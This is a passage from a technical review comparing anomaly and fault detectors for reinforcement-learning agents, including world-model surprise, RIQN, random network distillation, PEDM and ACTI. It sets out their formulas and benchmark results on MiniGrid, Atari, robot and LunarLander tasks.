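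Keeping many features creates a different problem, because the covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate. Suppose each state has 50 Gaussian features, and a rarely used action supplies only 100 independent normal states. The average squared distance of those states from their own mean is 49.5, close to the theoretical 50. For new normal states the average is about 104, because the estimated covariance also fits random variation in the original sample. The chi-squared threshold of 67.5, meant to flag 5% of normal states, would flag about 92% of new ones, unless they happened to lie closer to another action's group. With 10,000 states per action, the false-alarm rate returns to about 5%. Consecutive steps of an episode are similar, so a real agent needs more steps than this calculation implies.

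### Predicting features with a world model

A world model is a network that learns how an environment behaves, so that an agent can practise on its predictions. Zollicoffer and colleagues used DreamerV2, which compresses each image $x_t$ into a code $z_t$ and keeps a running summary $h_t$ of past codes and actions. It produces two probability distributions for the current code. The prior, $p(z_t\mid h_t)$, uses only the history. The posterior, $p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)$, also uses the new image. Their novelty score, called surprise, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

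$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,q]=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{q(z)},\qquad P=p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t),\quad q=p(z_t\mid h_t).$$

The score is zero when the image adds no information to the prediction made from the history. It resembles PEDM's prediction error more than a Mahalanobis distance, except that the prediction and the outcome are both codes. Because the history includes the actions, the score can rise when the physics changes even if every image looks familiar.

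To avoid choosing an alarm threshold by hand, the researchers compare surprise with a limit that the model computes at each step. With $h_0$ standing for an empty history, a step counts as normal if

$$\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[P\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)].$$

The right-hand side measures how much closer the model's prediction is to the posterior when it has only the image than when it has no information. Suppose the code records only whether a car is ahead, and the posterior gives this a probability of 0.9. The model gives 0.5 with no information and 0.8 with the image alone, so the limit is 0.37 − 0.04 = 0.33. If the prediction from the history is also 0.9, surprise is 0 and the step counts as normal. If that prediction is 0.1, surprise is 1.76, which exceeds the limit and triggers the alarm.

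The definition of KL divergence does not guarantee that normal steps satisfy this inequality. Early in training, the model flags every new observation. The researchers find that, once the model is trained, the limit stays above surprise in the normal environments. Their formal argument assumes the model has learned its environment perfectly.

### How the world-model detector performed

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal environments, froze them and moved them into altered versions, recording 300 episodes for each alteration. Five alterations change MiniGrid, a small grid game with a door and a key, including one where the door no longer opens. Twelve change the Atari games Boxing, Kangaroo, Freeway and SeaQuest, including invisible cars and disabled enemies. The other 24 change four simulated control tasks, such as controlling a walking robot, which the agent observes as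 images.

The main rival was RIQN, Danesh and Fern's ensemble of quantile networks, with five members and a million normal transitions for training. The researchers also built a second detector from the same world model. It decodes the prior and the posterior back into images and averages the differences between their pixels. Averaging the published AUROCs, with entries given as "at least 0.99" counted as 0.99, gives:

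| Altered environments | Alterations | Surprise | Pixel difference | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Atari | 12 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Control tasks, low noise | 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Control tasks, high noise | 4 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Control tasks, settings named "perturb" | 8 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Control tasks, damping or friction | 8 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

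The comparison between surprise and pixel difference is the best-controlled evidence that working in feature space helps, because both methods use the same world model on the same tasks. Surprise has a higher AUROC than pixel difference on 36 of the 41 alterations, an equal one on three and a lower one on two.

Learned features were worse than RIQN at detecting faint noise. On the walking robot, surprise scored 0.57 and RIQN scored 0.88. An encoder that ignores small variations in the pixels would produce this result, and the researchers note that RIQN is more sensitive to subtle changes in observations. DreamerV2 also learns to reconstruct its images, so a network trained only on reward might discard even more of this detail. When the damping changed on the four-legged robot, surprise was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51 in both settings. RIQN scored 0.43 and 0.49.

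RIQN's low Atari average includes scores far below 0.5, such as 0.27 on SeaQuest with its enemies disabled. Such a score means the prediction error usually fell after the change, perhaps because a game without enemies is easier to predict. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that both of their detectors beat RIQN on AUROC throughout MiniGrid and Atari, but their tables contain exceptions. RIQN scores 0.76 against 0.73 for surprise on a MiniGrid level with lava, and it beats the pixel difference on three alterations.

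The AUROCs use surprise alone, so they do not test the threshold-free alarm. That alarm's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment, while RIQN's averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks. RIQN's alarms often came sooner on the control tasks. On the pole-balancing task, they came 2 to 6 steps after the change, while the threshold-free alarm took 20 to 52 steps on five of six alterations. But RIQN's false-alarm rate on that task was 68%, and an alarm raised at random on 68% of steps would nearly always come within three steps.

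These results come from Zollicoffer and colleagues, who proposed the surprise detector. They tested RIQN on observations much larger than the short lists of readings Danesh and Fern built it for, though they adjusted its two alarm settings for the larger size. They say they developed their own methods before choosing the Atari and control environments. The tables give one average per alteration and don't show how much it would vary if the agent were retrained.

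Time within the episode may also affect the AUROCs. On normal runs, both world-model scores tend to be high in the first few steps, while the history is still nearly empty, and then fall. If the normal examples came from those early steps, the detectors' AUROCs would be lower.

### Dependence on the world model and its training

The same kind of score can perform very differently with another network. On Freeway, the researchers applied surprise to IRIS, a transformer-based world model. The AUROC was 0.77 for invisible cars, 0.88 for recoloured cars and 0.68 for frozen cars, whereas DreamerV2 reached at least 0.98 on all three. They attribute the gap to states that IRIS rarely sampled in training. They also had to reinterpret the terms of the formula for IRIS, so the two models differ in more than their features.

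Detection accuracy also depends on what the agent saw in training. In another MiniGrid experiment, the researchers disabled the goal and counted only transitions that touched the fake goal as novel. The surprise detector's accuracy was 0.49, the pixel detector's 0.46 and RIQN's 0.21. The agent had always travelled from left to right and had never needed to look back at the door from the far side, so the surprise detector flagged that view instead of the fault. Training from both sides of the map raised its accuracy to 0.91. Any feature detector fitted to one policy's experience can mistake an unfamiliar view for a fault, because a successful policy visits only a small part of its environment.

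### The missing comparison

No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested policy-feature distances and dynamics-model ensembles on the same injected faults. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues describe their Mahalanobis detector as a state or transition detector, not one that uses a deep network's features. In the later preprint, they gave detectors the raw states or, for a game with pixel observations, a fixed random projection, so that no detector would gain from its choice of representation. They therefore did not test policy features.

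The test by Zollicoffer and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, but its two main detectors differ in several ways. Surprise compares learned codes and uses the agent's actions and a single world model. RIQN, as Danesh and Fern designed it, predicts raw readings from past readings, without the actions, and averages over an ensemble. Surprise's lead on damping and friction could therefore come from the actions as easily as from the learned features. Running an ensemble such as PEDM once on raw states and once on the policy's features would separate these explanations.

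## What evidence is there for exploration-bonus scores?

No head-to-head test on injected faults appears to include random network distillation (RND), the exploration bonus that scores an observation by how badly a trained network copies a frozen random one. RND is not among the eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues ran in OOD-RL-Bench or the fifteen in their later preprint. It is also missing from the eight methods that Haider and colleagues compared with PEDM, and from the smaller comparisons by Danesh and Fern, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, Nasvytis and colleagues, Aljaafari and colleagues, and Prashant and colleagues. The most similar method is one of Sedlmeier and colleagues' value ensembles, which adds the output of a fixed random network to each head, but its score is the disagreement among the heads rather than a copying error.

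These tests include other exploration bonuses under different names. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) that some bonuses shrink with the number of past visits $n$, for example as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that a density model can replace the count when there are too many states. A kernel density detector works in nearly the same way. Other bonuses use the error of a model that predicts the next state, and the fifteen-detector suite includes such a model. For RND itself, the evidence is indirect and comes from two related fields.

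### Penalising unfamiliar actions

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't act in the environment. It may overestimate the value of an action that the recordings don't contain, and it never gets to try the action and find out. Rezaeifar and colleagues proposed lowering the value of such actions with a novelty bonus $b$. Subtracting the bonus from the recorded rewards would change almost nothing, because every recorded action is familiar. They therefore subtract it from the estimated value of the action $a'$ that the agent would choose next:

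$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')-b(s',a')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

"Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration" first tried RND with the state and action together as input. On recordings of a simulated walking robot, RND gave recorded actions nearly the same scores as random actions, shuffled actions and recorded actions with added noise. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder separated the groups much better, so the paper used that instead. It suggested that RND may not extend easily from images and finite lists of actions to continuous control.

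Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the experiment on the same recordings and got the opposite result. RND gave higher scores to random and noisy actions, and separated them about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. Nikulin and colleagues found one difference between the earlier group's code and their own, which was that the earlier group's predictor had two fewer layers than the target. A predictor too small to copy the target even on normal data keeps a large error there, and this can hide the extra error on unfamiliar inputs. The earlier paper doesn't list its final RND settings, so Nikulin and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause.

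RND still worked badly as a penalty, and they traced this to how the action enters the fixed network. An agent with continuous actions lowers the penalty by following its gradient towards more familiar actions. To isolate this step, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates, so that the agent had little to do except reduce the penalty. They ran this on three datasets with three seeds each. When the fixed network received the state and action as one joined list, the agent's penalty stayed far above that of the recorded actions. It fell to about the right level when the state instead rescaled and shifted the activations $h$ that the network computed from the action:

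$$f(h,s)=\gamma(s)\odot h+\beta(s),$$

where $\gamma(s)$ and $\beta(s)$ are lists of numbers computed from the state and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the gradients from the joined list were noisy and pointed to familiar actions only from close by, while the gradients from the second design were smooth everywhere.

With this change, the RND agent averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, compared with 73.6 for the best other method without an ensemble. Among ensemble methods, EDAC also averaged 85.2. RORL averaged 85.7, but on only 15 of the datasets, and the RND agent averaged 82.3 on those 15. On six maze datasets, the RND agent scored 76.6 and the best ensemble 83.6. Nikulin and colleagues used four seeds and chose the penalty strength from eleven candidates, separately for each locomotion dataset.

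These results are rewards earned by an agent, so they are weak evidence about detection. A penalty must separate unfamiliar actions from familiar ones and have a gradient the agent can follow. A detector needs only the separation, which RND already achieved when its inputs were simply concatenated. The plot of scores is therefore the relevant result for detection, but it covers one dataset and comes without an AUROC. It also concerns unfamiliar actions in familiar states, whereas a frozen policy facing a fault mostly keeps choosing its usual actions and gets different outcomes.

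Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, still consider RND's bonus inconsistent and too weak at telling inputs apart. They train the predictor on a distribution of random networks instead of a single one, and report better results in both exploration and offline learning. Their evidence again concerns the agent's performance, not fault alarms.

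### RND among failure detectors for robots

Robotics researchers compare other methods with RND. For example, *InFeR* (2025), a study of visual navigation, includes it among the baselines for recognising unfamiliar scenes. Other groups test whether it can predict if a run will fail on robot arms whose policies learn by imitating demonstrations, without a reward.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores, with thresholds set on successful runs. RND received the observations together with the robot's planned actions. The simulated part has four tasks, each run normally and with the camera shifted 10 cm upwards partway through, which makes it similar to an injection test. With two accuracy measures, this gives 16 comparisons. The tests on real robots give another 12, but with only 50 runs each instead of 2,000. The table counts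 how often four of the scores came in the top three or first:

| Score | Simulation: top three, first (of 16) | Real robots: top three, first (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO, the group's own density score | 11, 9 | 9, 7 |
| RND | 10, 2 | 8, 0 |
| STAC, inconsistency between successive action plans | 9, 4 | not run |
| PCA-kmeans, distance to the nearest cluster of normal features | 3, 0 | 7, 1 |

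A score ranked at random among nine would reach the top three in about five of 16 comparisons, so RND did clearly better than chance. But it rarely came first, and it was among the three fastest in only three of eight speed comparisons. Xu and colleagues left out ensembles, citing the computation they require and earlier work in which RND had done better. Their test therefore doesn't show how RND compares with the family that has won most injection tests.

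In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) applied RND to the output of the policy's image encoder and, separately, to the planned actions. They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks with five seeds. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. Detection time is the share of the maximum run length that passes before the alarm.

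| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| RND on planned actions | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| RND on observation features | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Entropy of the planned actions | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER, which needs both RND on features and entropy to be high | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The group itself proposed the last two detectors and RND on features. For every method, it chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results across the test tasks, so all of these figures may be optimistic.

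PCA-kmeans measures distance in the same features that RND uses, so comparing the two is the closest available comparison between an exploration bonus and an embedding distance. RND scored 0.06 higher on average across five tasks, but almost all of that lead comes from a task in which a robot pushes a chair, where RND scored 0.80 and PCA-kmeans 0.50. On the other four tasks, the average difference is under 0.01. RND's score on the chair task also had a standard deviation of 0.14 across seeds, by far the largest in the test.

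*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) gives separate results for a changed camera and a changed starting position of the robot. RND on observation features raised alarms the earliest of the five detectors, 8% and 7% of the way through the run, respectively. It flagged 100% and 99% of the failed runs, but also 78% and 54% of the successful ones. Its balanced accuracy was the lowest of the five with the changed camera (0.61) and the second lowest with the changed start (0.72).

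Those figures might look much better in an injection test. If a robot finishes its task despite a shifted camera, an alarm counts as false in a failure test but correct in an injection test. Some of RND's "false" alarms may have correctly detected novelty, but we can't tell how many because the figures don't separate successful runs under normal conditions from successful runs under changed ones. Conversely, a score that stays low when the robot copes with a change is useful for predicting failure but would count as a miss in an injection test.

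### Changed physics and familiar states

After fitting, RND on single states is a fixed function $g(s)$, so a state gets the same score however the agent reached it. Let $s$ be a state from a clean run and $\tilde s$ a state from a run with a fault. The AUROC depends only on how $g(\tilde s)$ ranks against $g(s)$. If the fault changes how the agent moves but not how often it visits each state, $s$ and $\tilde s$ have the same distribution, so by symmetry the AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever the network's weights, size or training time.

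Suppose an agent moves around a ring of four positions and its policy always pushes clockwise. On a clean run it visits positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and repeats. If a fault reverses the motor, it visits 0, 3, 2, 1 and repeats. Over eight steps the agent is at each position twice in both runs, so the two sets of RND scores are identical.

Adding the action, as in the offline experiments, doesn't help here. The logged action is "clockwise" at every step, so the state-action pairs are also the same in both runs. The fault shows only in the whole transition. The step from 0 to 3 under a clockwise push never occurred in the normal data, so the predictor never trained on it and its error there should be higher.

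Unlike the fault in the ring example, most real faults eventually take the agent into unusual states, which RND can react to. Observation delay is closer to the ring example, but RND may still detect it if its input includes actions as well as states, because the logged action no longer matches the delayed state.

### What a fair entry would need

OOD-RL-Bench lets users register new detectors without changing its main program, and its developers publish the trained policy and configuration. Users could therefore add RND as three detectors, one fitted on states, one on states with actions and one on whole transitions. In the later preprint, every detector that can use clean runs is fitted on the same 30. Römer and colleagues got RND to work with as few as 10 runs, but their version reused the policy's already trained image encoder. On raw states, RND would have to learn from the 30 runs alone.

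The transition version also depends on input scaling. Suppose a position has a standard deviation of 2, and changes by about 0.02 per step with a standard deviation of 0.01. A fault that doubles the change moves the next position by an extra 0.02. If the network receives the two positions, each divided by 2, the fault shifts its input by only 0.01, which will probably have little effect on the error. If it receives the change itself, divided by 0.01, the shift is 2. Mittag and colleagues' transition models predict the change in state for a similar input, so RND should have the same option. The standard deviations should come from clean fitting data and have a lower limit, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn small, harmless variations into extreme inputs.

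It is harder to decide when to stop training the predictor. If training is too short, the predictor has large errors on normal data as well. The digit experiment by Burda and colleagues eased the concern that long training might let the predictor copy the target everywhere, but it doesn't show when to stop for 30 lander runs. Choosing the step with the best AUROC would use the injected faults for tuning. A fairer rule would use only clean data, for instance by stopping when the error on held-out normal runs levels off.

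The predictor's size needs a similar rule because published advice conflicts. Nikulin and colleagues kept the predictor and target the same size after finding that, when observations were states rather than images, a larger predictor sometimes copied the target too well on unfamiliar inputs. Römer and colleagues, working with image features, used six layers for the predictor and four for the target.

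They also used the same successful runs to fit RND and to set its thresholds. They note that their guarantee on false alarms strictly requires separate sets, but report that sharing the runs worked well. Sharing them may still have made the thresholds too low and contributed to RND's false alarms, a risk with any learned detector.

Refitting with several seeds matters more for RND than for a plain distance, because each seed draws a new target network. Mittag and colleagues fit their learned detectors with three seeds. RND's score may also need smoothing over time. Römer and colleagues found that judging each step alone flagged most successful runs, and that summing scores over a sliding window removed many of these false alarms but added a slight delay. A benchmark that smooths other detectors' scores should also smooth RND's.

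## Which detector leads when eight face nine faults under one protocol?

PEDM has the highest average score in OOD-RL-Bench, the benchmark that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew published in July 2026, but it raises alarms later than the other seven detectors. Ensembles won earlier comparisons, up to 2025, but in separate tests with different agents, faults and competing detectors. In OOD-RL-Bench, all eight detectors scored the same LunarLander flights, and the measures compare each flight with a matching fault-free flight over the same time steps.

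The researchers flew one trained policy for 30 clean fitting runs and 20 runs of each fault. They wrote five of the nine faults into recordings and applied the other four live. They computed every measure for each run, averaged it over the 20 runs, and weighted the nine faults equally.

The group tested eight established detectors and none of its own. It describes the rankings as an example of what the framework can produce, not as a comprehensive study of detectors.

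Most of the eight are familiar from the formulas above, and the detector called "time series features" is the rolling-window kind. The autoencoder squeezes its input into a short code, rebuilds the input from the code and uses the rebuilding error as its score. The Lyapunov-divergence detector borrows an idea from the study of chaos, where small differences between two trajectories grow quickly. For the current window of readings $y_t$ it finds the most similar window $y_j$ in normal data and measures how fast the two move apart over the next $H$ steps:

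$$z_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\lVert y_{t+h}-y_{j+h}\rVert+\epsilon}{\lVert y_t-y_j\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

If the windows start 0.1 apart and are 0.2 apart at every later step, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. When a sensor suddenly reads too high by a fixed amount, its window starts far from the nearest normal window and stays about equally far away. The ratio of later distance to starting distance is then near 1 and the score is near 0, however large the error is.

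### The averages

The table adds AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. AUPRC averages precision, the share of flagged steps that are anomalous, as the threshold falls and the detector catches more anomalous steps. Guessing gives about 0.5 here because there is one clean score for every anomalous score. The last two columns give the false-positive rate at 95% recall and the average number of steps to the first alarm, where 334 means no alarm.

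| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | False-positive rate | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Window features | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.717 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.675 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
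| CUSUM | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM leads window features by 0.035 in AUROC, but by only 0.004 in AUPRC and 0.006 in false-positive rate. Almost all of the AUROC lead comes from two faults, delayed readings and action-conditioned dynamics, on which PEDM scored 0.164 and 0.147 higher. On the other seven faults, both detectors average an AUROC of 0.933.

PEDM's lead also depends on the mix of faults. Three of the nine are versions of the same enlargement of the lander's movements, and PEDM leads on all three. Counting them as one fault would cut its lead from 0.035 to about 0.022. The averages have no confidence intervals and all depend on one policy, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a gap of this size would remain after retraining the lander.

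Scores fall quickly below the top two detectors. Lyapunov divergence's raw AUROC of 0.901 mostly reflects drift over the flight, though it would have looked excellent under the older scoring method.

### Who wins on which fault

| Fault | Applied to | Best AUROC | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | recording | window features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| State feature dropout | recording | window features | 0.998 | 0.000 |
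| Correlation break | recording | window features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Regime switch | recording | kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| Observation delay | recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| Stuck actuator | live | kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 |
| Dynamics scaling | live | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | live | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 |
| Gradual drift | live | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 |

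Window features do best on faults that make readings jump from step to step. The correlation break, which shuffles a reading across time without changing its overall distribution, shows why most clearly. Suppose a reading falls by one unit per step over the 334 steps after onset. After shuffling, neighbouring values differ by about 112 units on average. Statistics on the size of recent changes detect this almost at once.

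These wins are weak evidence against PEDM because the three faults are easy to detect. The benchmark doesn't list PEDM's score on each fault, but PEDM's overall average implies a mean of at least 0.94 across the three.

Kernel density performs best on faults that take the lander's state somewhere unusual. The regime switch does this at the step of onset, and Mahalanobis distance scores nearly as high there, with an AUROC of 0.981. The stuck actuator takes longer, because density detects the unusual position and speed that result from the repeated engine command, not the jammed engine itself. For the first steps after onset the lander is still close to a normal flight path, which probably explains why catching 95% of the faulty steps means flagging about half of the clean ones.

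Mahalanobis distance reached 0.889 on the stuck actuator. Part of kernel density's small advantage may come from the shape of the normal data. Data from a lander in flight and one at rest on the pad form separate clusters, which a single mean and covariance fit badly. Both detectors are weak on the seven faults that don't displace the state, where kernel density averages 0.66 and Mahalanobis distance 0.57.

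PEDM leads when the same command produces a different movement. On dynamics scaling, its margin over window features is small, at 0.927 against 0.899, because bigger movements also enlarge the changes that the window statistics measure. The 0.927 is for a severity of 0.8 and drops with weaker scaling. On gradual drift, the margin is wider, at 0.869 against 0.799. PEDM takes the action into account, so it can detect a movement slightly too large for the command, while the window detector has to compare that movement with all those that occur in normal flight.

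### The two hard faults

Observation delay is the only recording fault on which PEDM has a large advantage, but PEDM still does poorly on it. After its first steps, a delay is visible only as a mismatch between the observations and the logged commands. Window features don't use the commands and scored 0.533, close to guessing.

For action-conditioned dynamics, PEDM's 0.636 may be close to the best score the fault's direct effect allows. The earlier calculation gave a limit of 0.65 if the main engine fires on 30% of steps, and the limit would equal PEDM's score at about 27%. The benchmark doesn't report how often the engine fires. In their follow-up, Mittag and colleagues excluded LunarLander's version of the fault because, for at least one policy, the triggering action occurred on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps. At 20%, the limit would be 0.60.

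The false-positive rates on this fault are harder to interpret. Window features have the lowest, at 0.764, even though their AUROC of 0.489 is slightly worse than guessing. Guessing should give a rate of about 0.95 within a single run, but the benchmark averages over runs. If the faulty flight happens to score higher than its twin at every step in half of the runs and lower at every step in the other half, the average AUROC and the average false-positive rate are both 0.5, even though the detector has learned nothing about the fault. The same effect may explain Lyapunov divergence's 0.742, which just beats Mahalanobis distance.

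Both faults were hard to inject as well as to detect. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues had to exclude each from four of six environments. On LunarLander, where they could test observation delay with ten retrained policies, PEDM again led, with a modest score of 0.733.

### The best ranker is the slowest to alarm

PEDM took 271.9 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. On its quickest fault, it averaged 115 steps. On the four faults where it has the best AUROC, it averaged 320 steps, and on action-conditioned dynamics it raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

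The table compares the detector with the best AUROC and the fastest detector on the five faults where their delays differ clearly:

| Fault | Best AUROC: steps to alarm | Fastest: steps to alarm | AUROC of the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation delay | PEDM: 322.8 | window features: 72.6 | 0.533 |
| Stuck actuator | kernel density: 45.3 | Mahalanobis: 32.1 | 0.889 |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM: 297.3 | window features: 26.9 | 0.899 |
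| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM: 334.0 | CUSUM: 145.9 | 0.470 |
| Gradual drift | PEDM: 326.1 | window features: 81.3 | 0.799 |

On dynamics scaling, PEDM ranks the faulty steps slightly better than window features but takes eleven times as long to raise an alarm, which comes near the end of the flight. The score itself can react quickly, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* plots the errors of PEDM's individual samples in one Pusher run where a force starts pushing the robot arm at step 50, and most of the errors rise immediately.

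The delay comes from the alarm threshold, which is the largest score on held-out normal data, so one badly predicted step in a clean flight can raise it. Touchdown plausibly causes such errors, because the leg-contact readings jump from 0 to 1 and learned models tend to make larger errors near contacts. PEDM's AUPRC is lower than its AUROC on all four faults where it leads (0.883 against 0.927 on dynamics scaling), which suggests that some clean steps get some of its highest scores. Mittag and colleagues later set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores and measured an average delay of 12.5 steps for PEDM, although on different faults and environments.

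A short detection delay can also be misleading. CUSUM was the fastest detector on action-conditioned dynamics, but its scores tended to be lower on the faulty flights than on the matching clean ones, so its alarms probably had nothing to do with the fault. The same doubt applies to window features on delayed readings. The benchmark's delay tables don't include how often each threshold flags clean steps, so a detector that alarms too readily looks fast.

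Window features nevertheless have the best record. They had a good AUROC and the earliest alarms on dynamics scaling and gradual drift, and on drift the alarm came when the fault was about 40% of the way to full strength. Judging by the published averages, they were the fastest detector or within about five steps of the fastest on every fault except action-conditioned dynamics.

### Expected and actual winners

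The researchers stated what they expected from each detector before giving their results. Their predictions held most clearly for PEDM on the faults that change the dynamics. Kernel density also did best on displaced states, as they predicted. They were surprised that Mahalanobis distance didn't lead on noise, dropout or shuffled readings, and suggest that it suits these faults less well because the faults are non-Gaussian or break the relations between readings. As its formula implies, it was strong on the two faults that displace states and weak elsewhere.

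Ensemble disagreement led on no fault, which is consistent with its formula, although Mittag and colleagues had expected it to respond to changed dynamics as PEDM does. Their follow-up, which gives the scores that the first benchmark leaves out, tested ten retrained landers. Disagreement scored 0.54 on dynamics scaling and 0.53 on gradual drift, compared with 0.79 and 0.73 for PEDM. They also credit disagreement with low detection delays in the first benchmark, but its average of 131.6 steps is only the fourth shortest of the eight.

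CUSUM fell furthest short of expectations. The researchers described gradual drift as well suited to methods that accumulate evidence of change, yet CUSUM averaged 0.495 over the nine faults and scored 0.50 on LunarLander's gradual drift in the follow-up. They were referring to sustained shifts in "a selected residual statistic", such as a prediction error. The drift makes each movement larger but need not push any reading steadily to one side of its mean, so a sum over the readings themselves has little to accumulate.

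The window features came second overall, which was better than expected, and their average matches PEDM's on seven of the nine faults. The researchers had thought these features would catch faults that disturb the order of readings over time, but that performance might depend heavily on which features they chose.

The top two detectors both rank faulty steps well on most of the suite, so Mittag and colleagues' conclusion that a detector reliable on one kind of fault will inevitably be insensitive to another is too strong for them. It does hold for the detectors that score single states. The trade-off in these results is that PEDM ranks faulty steps better on the two hardest faults, while the window features raise alarms much earlier.

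## Does the ranking hold across environments and retrained policies?

PEDM's first place in OOD-RL-Bench is based on a single trained lander agent. Mittag and colleagues ran a larger test in November 2026, with fifteen detectors, six environments and ten separately trained policies per environment. PEDM again had the highest average AUROC of the established detectors, but the group's own new detector, ACTI, scored higher. The order of the others varied by environment.

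### Sixty policies and four shared faults

Of the six environments, LunarLander and Acrobot are small control tasks. The simulated robots are HalfCheetah, Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, whose state has 45 numbers. The sixth environment is a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout on a 10 × 10 grid. Episodes last 500 steps in the control tasks and 1,000 in the others, and every fault starts a third of the way through the episode.

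The researchers trained ten policies per environment from a fixed list of seeds and kept all ten regardless of performance. They repeated the whole procedure for each policy, with new clean runs, newly fitted detectors and new thresholds. Episodes from the same policy share its behavior and its detectors, so the analysis treats each policy as one observation. The 95% intervals come from resampling policies within each environment, so they show how much a result might change with retrained policies, but not how much it might change in a seventh environment.

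The main ranking uses only the four faults that passed the severity screening in all six environments: Gaussian noise, feature dropout, the regime switch and the stuck actuator. The researchers had planned to require at least six faults but lowered the minimum to four after the screening, before they ran any detector. Three of the four remaining faults corrupt recordings. The faults that rescale the dynamics, on which PEDM had led in OOD-RL-Bench, all dropped out.

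### How ACTI scores a transition

A large prediction error can mean that a transition is abnormal or merely that it is hard to predict. Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI) was designed to cancel out the second cause by comparing two predictions, one forwards in time and one backwards. The idea came from statistical physics, where the same kind of comparison measures how irreversible a process is, though Mittag and colleagues claim no physical meaning for their score.

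One network predicts the change of state, $s_{t+1}-s_t$, from $s_t$ and $a_t$. A second network of the same width predicts the reverse change, $s_t-s_{t+1}$, from $s_{t+1}$ and $a_t$. Treating each network's errors as Gaussian, with a covariance estimated from normal data, turns the predictions into likelihoods $q_f$ and $q_r$. The score starts from the difference of their logarithms:

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

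The detector then measures how far this difference lies from its normal value at the same time step, using the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of separate clean runs, and averages the last 20 results:

$$z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\max(\sigma(t),10^{-6})},\qquad S_t=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19}z_{t-j}.$$

Early in an episode the average covers only the steps so far.

The fifteen detectors also include three related to ACTI. The state-only version leaves the action out of both networks. The occupancy detector is a Mahalanobis distance on the state and action together, and a hybrid adds that distance to ACTI. ACTI-Forward, a control left out of the ranking, keeps ACTI's calibration and averaging but scores each step by $-\log q_f$ alone.

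### The ranking

The table gives matched-time AUROCs on the four shared faults, with equal weight for each environment in the last column.

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid | Breakout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| ACTI with occupancy | 0.929 | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.907 | 0.957 |
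| State-only ACTI | 0.933 | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.908 | 0.949 |
| PEDM | 0.885 | 0.904 | 0.969 | 0.961 | 0.981 | 0.805 | 0.917 |
| Single-model prediction error | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.821 | 0.911 |
| DEXTER | 0.907 | 0.832 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.958 | 0.838 | 0.905 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.889 | 0.848 | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.927 | 0.791 | 0.900 |
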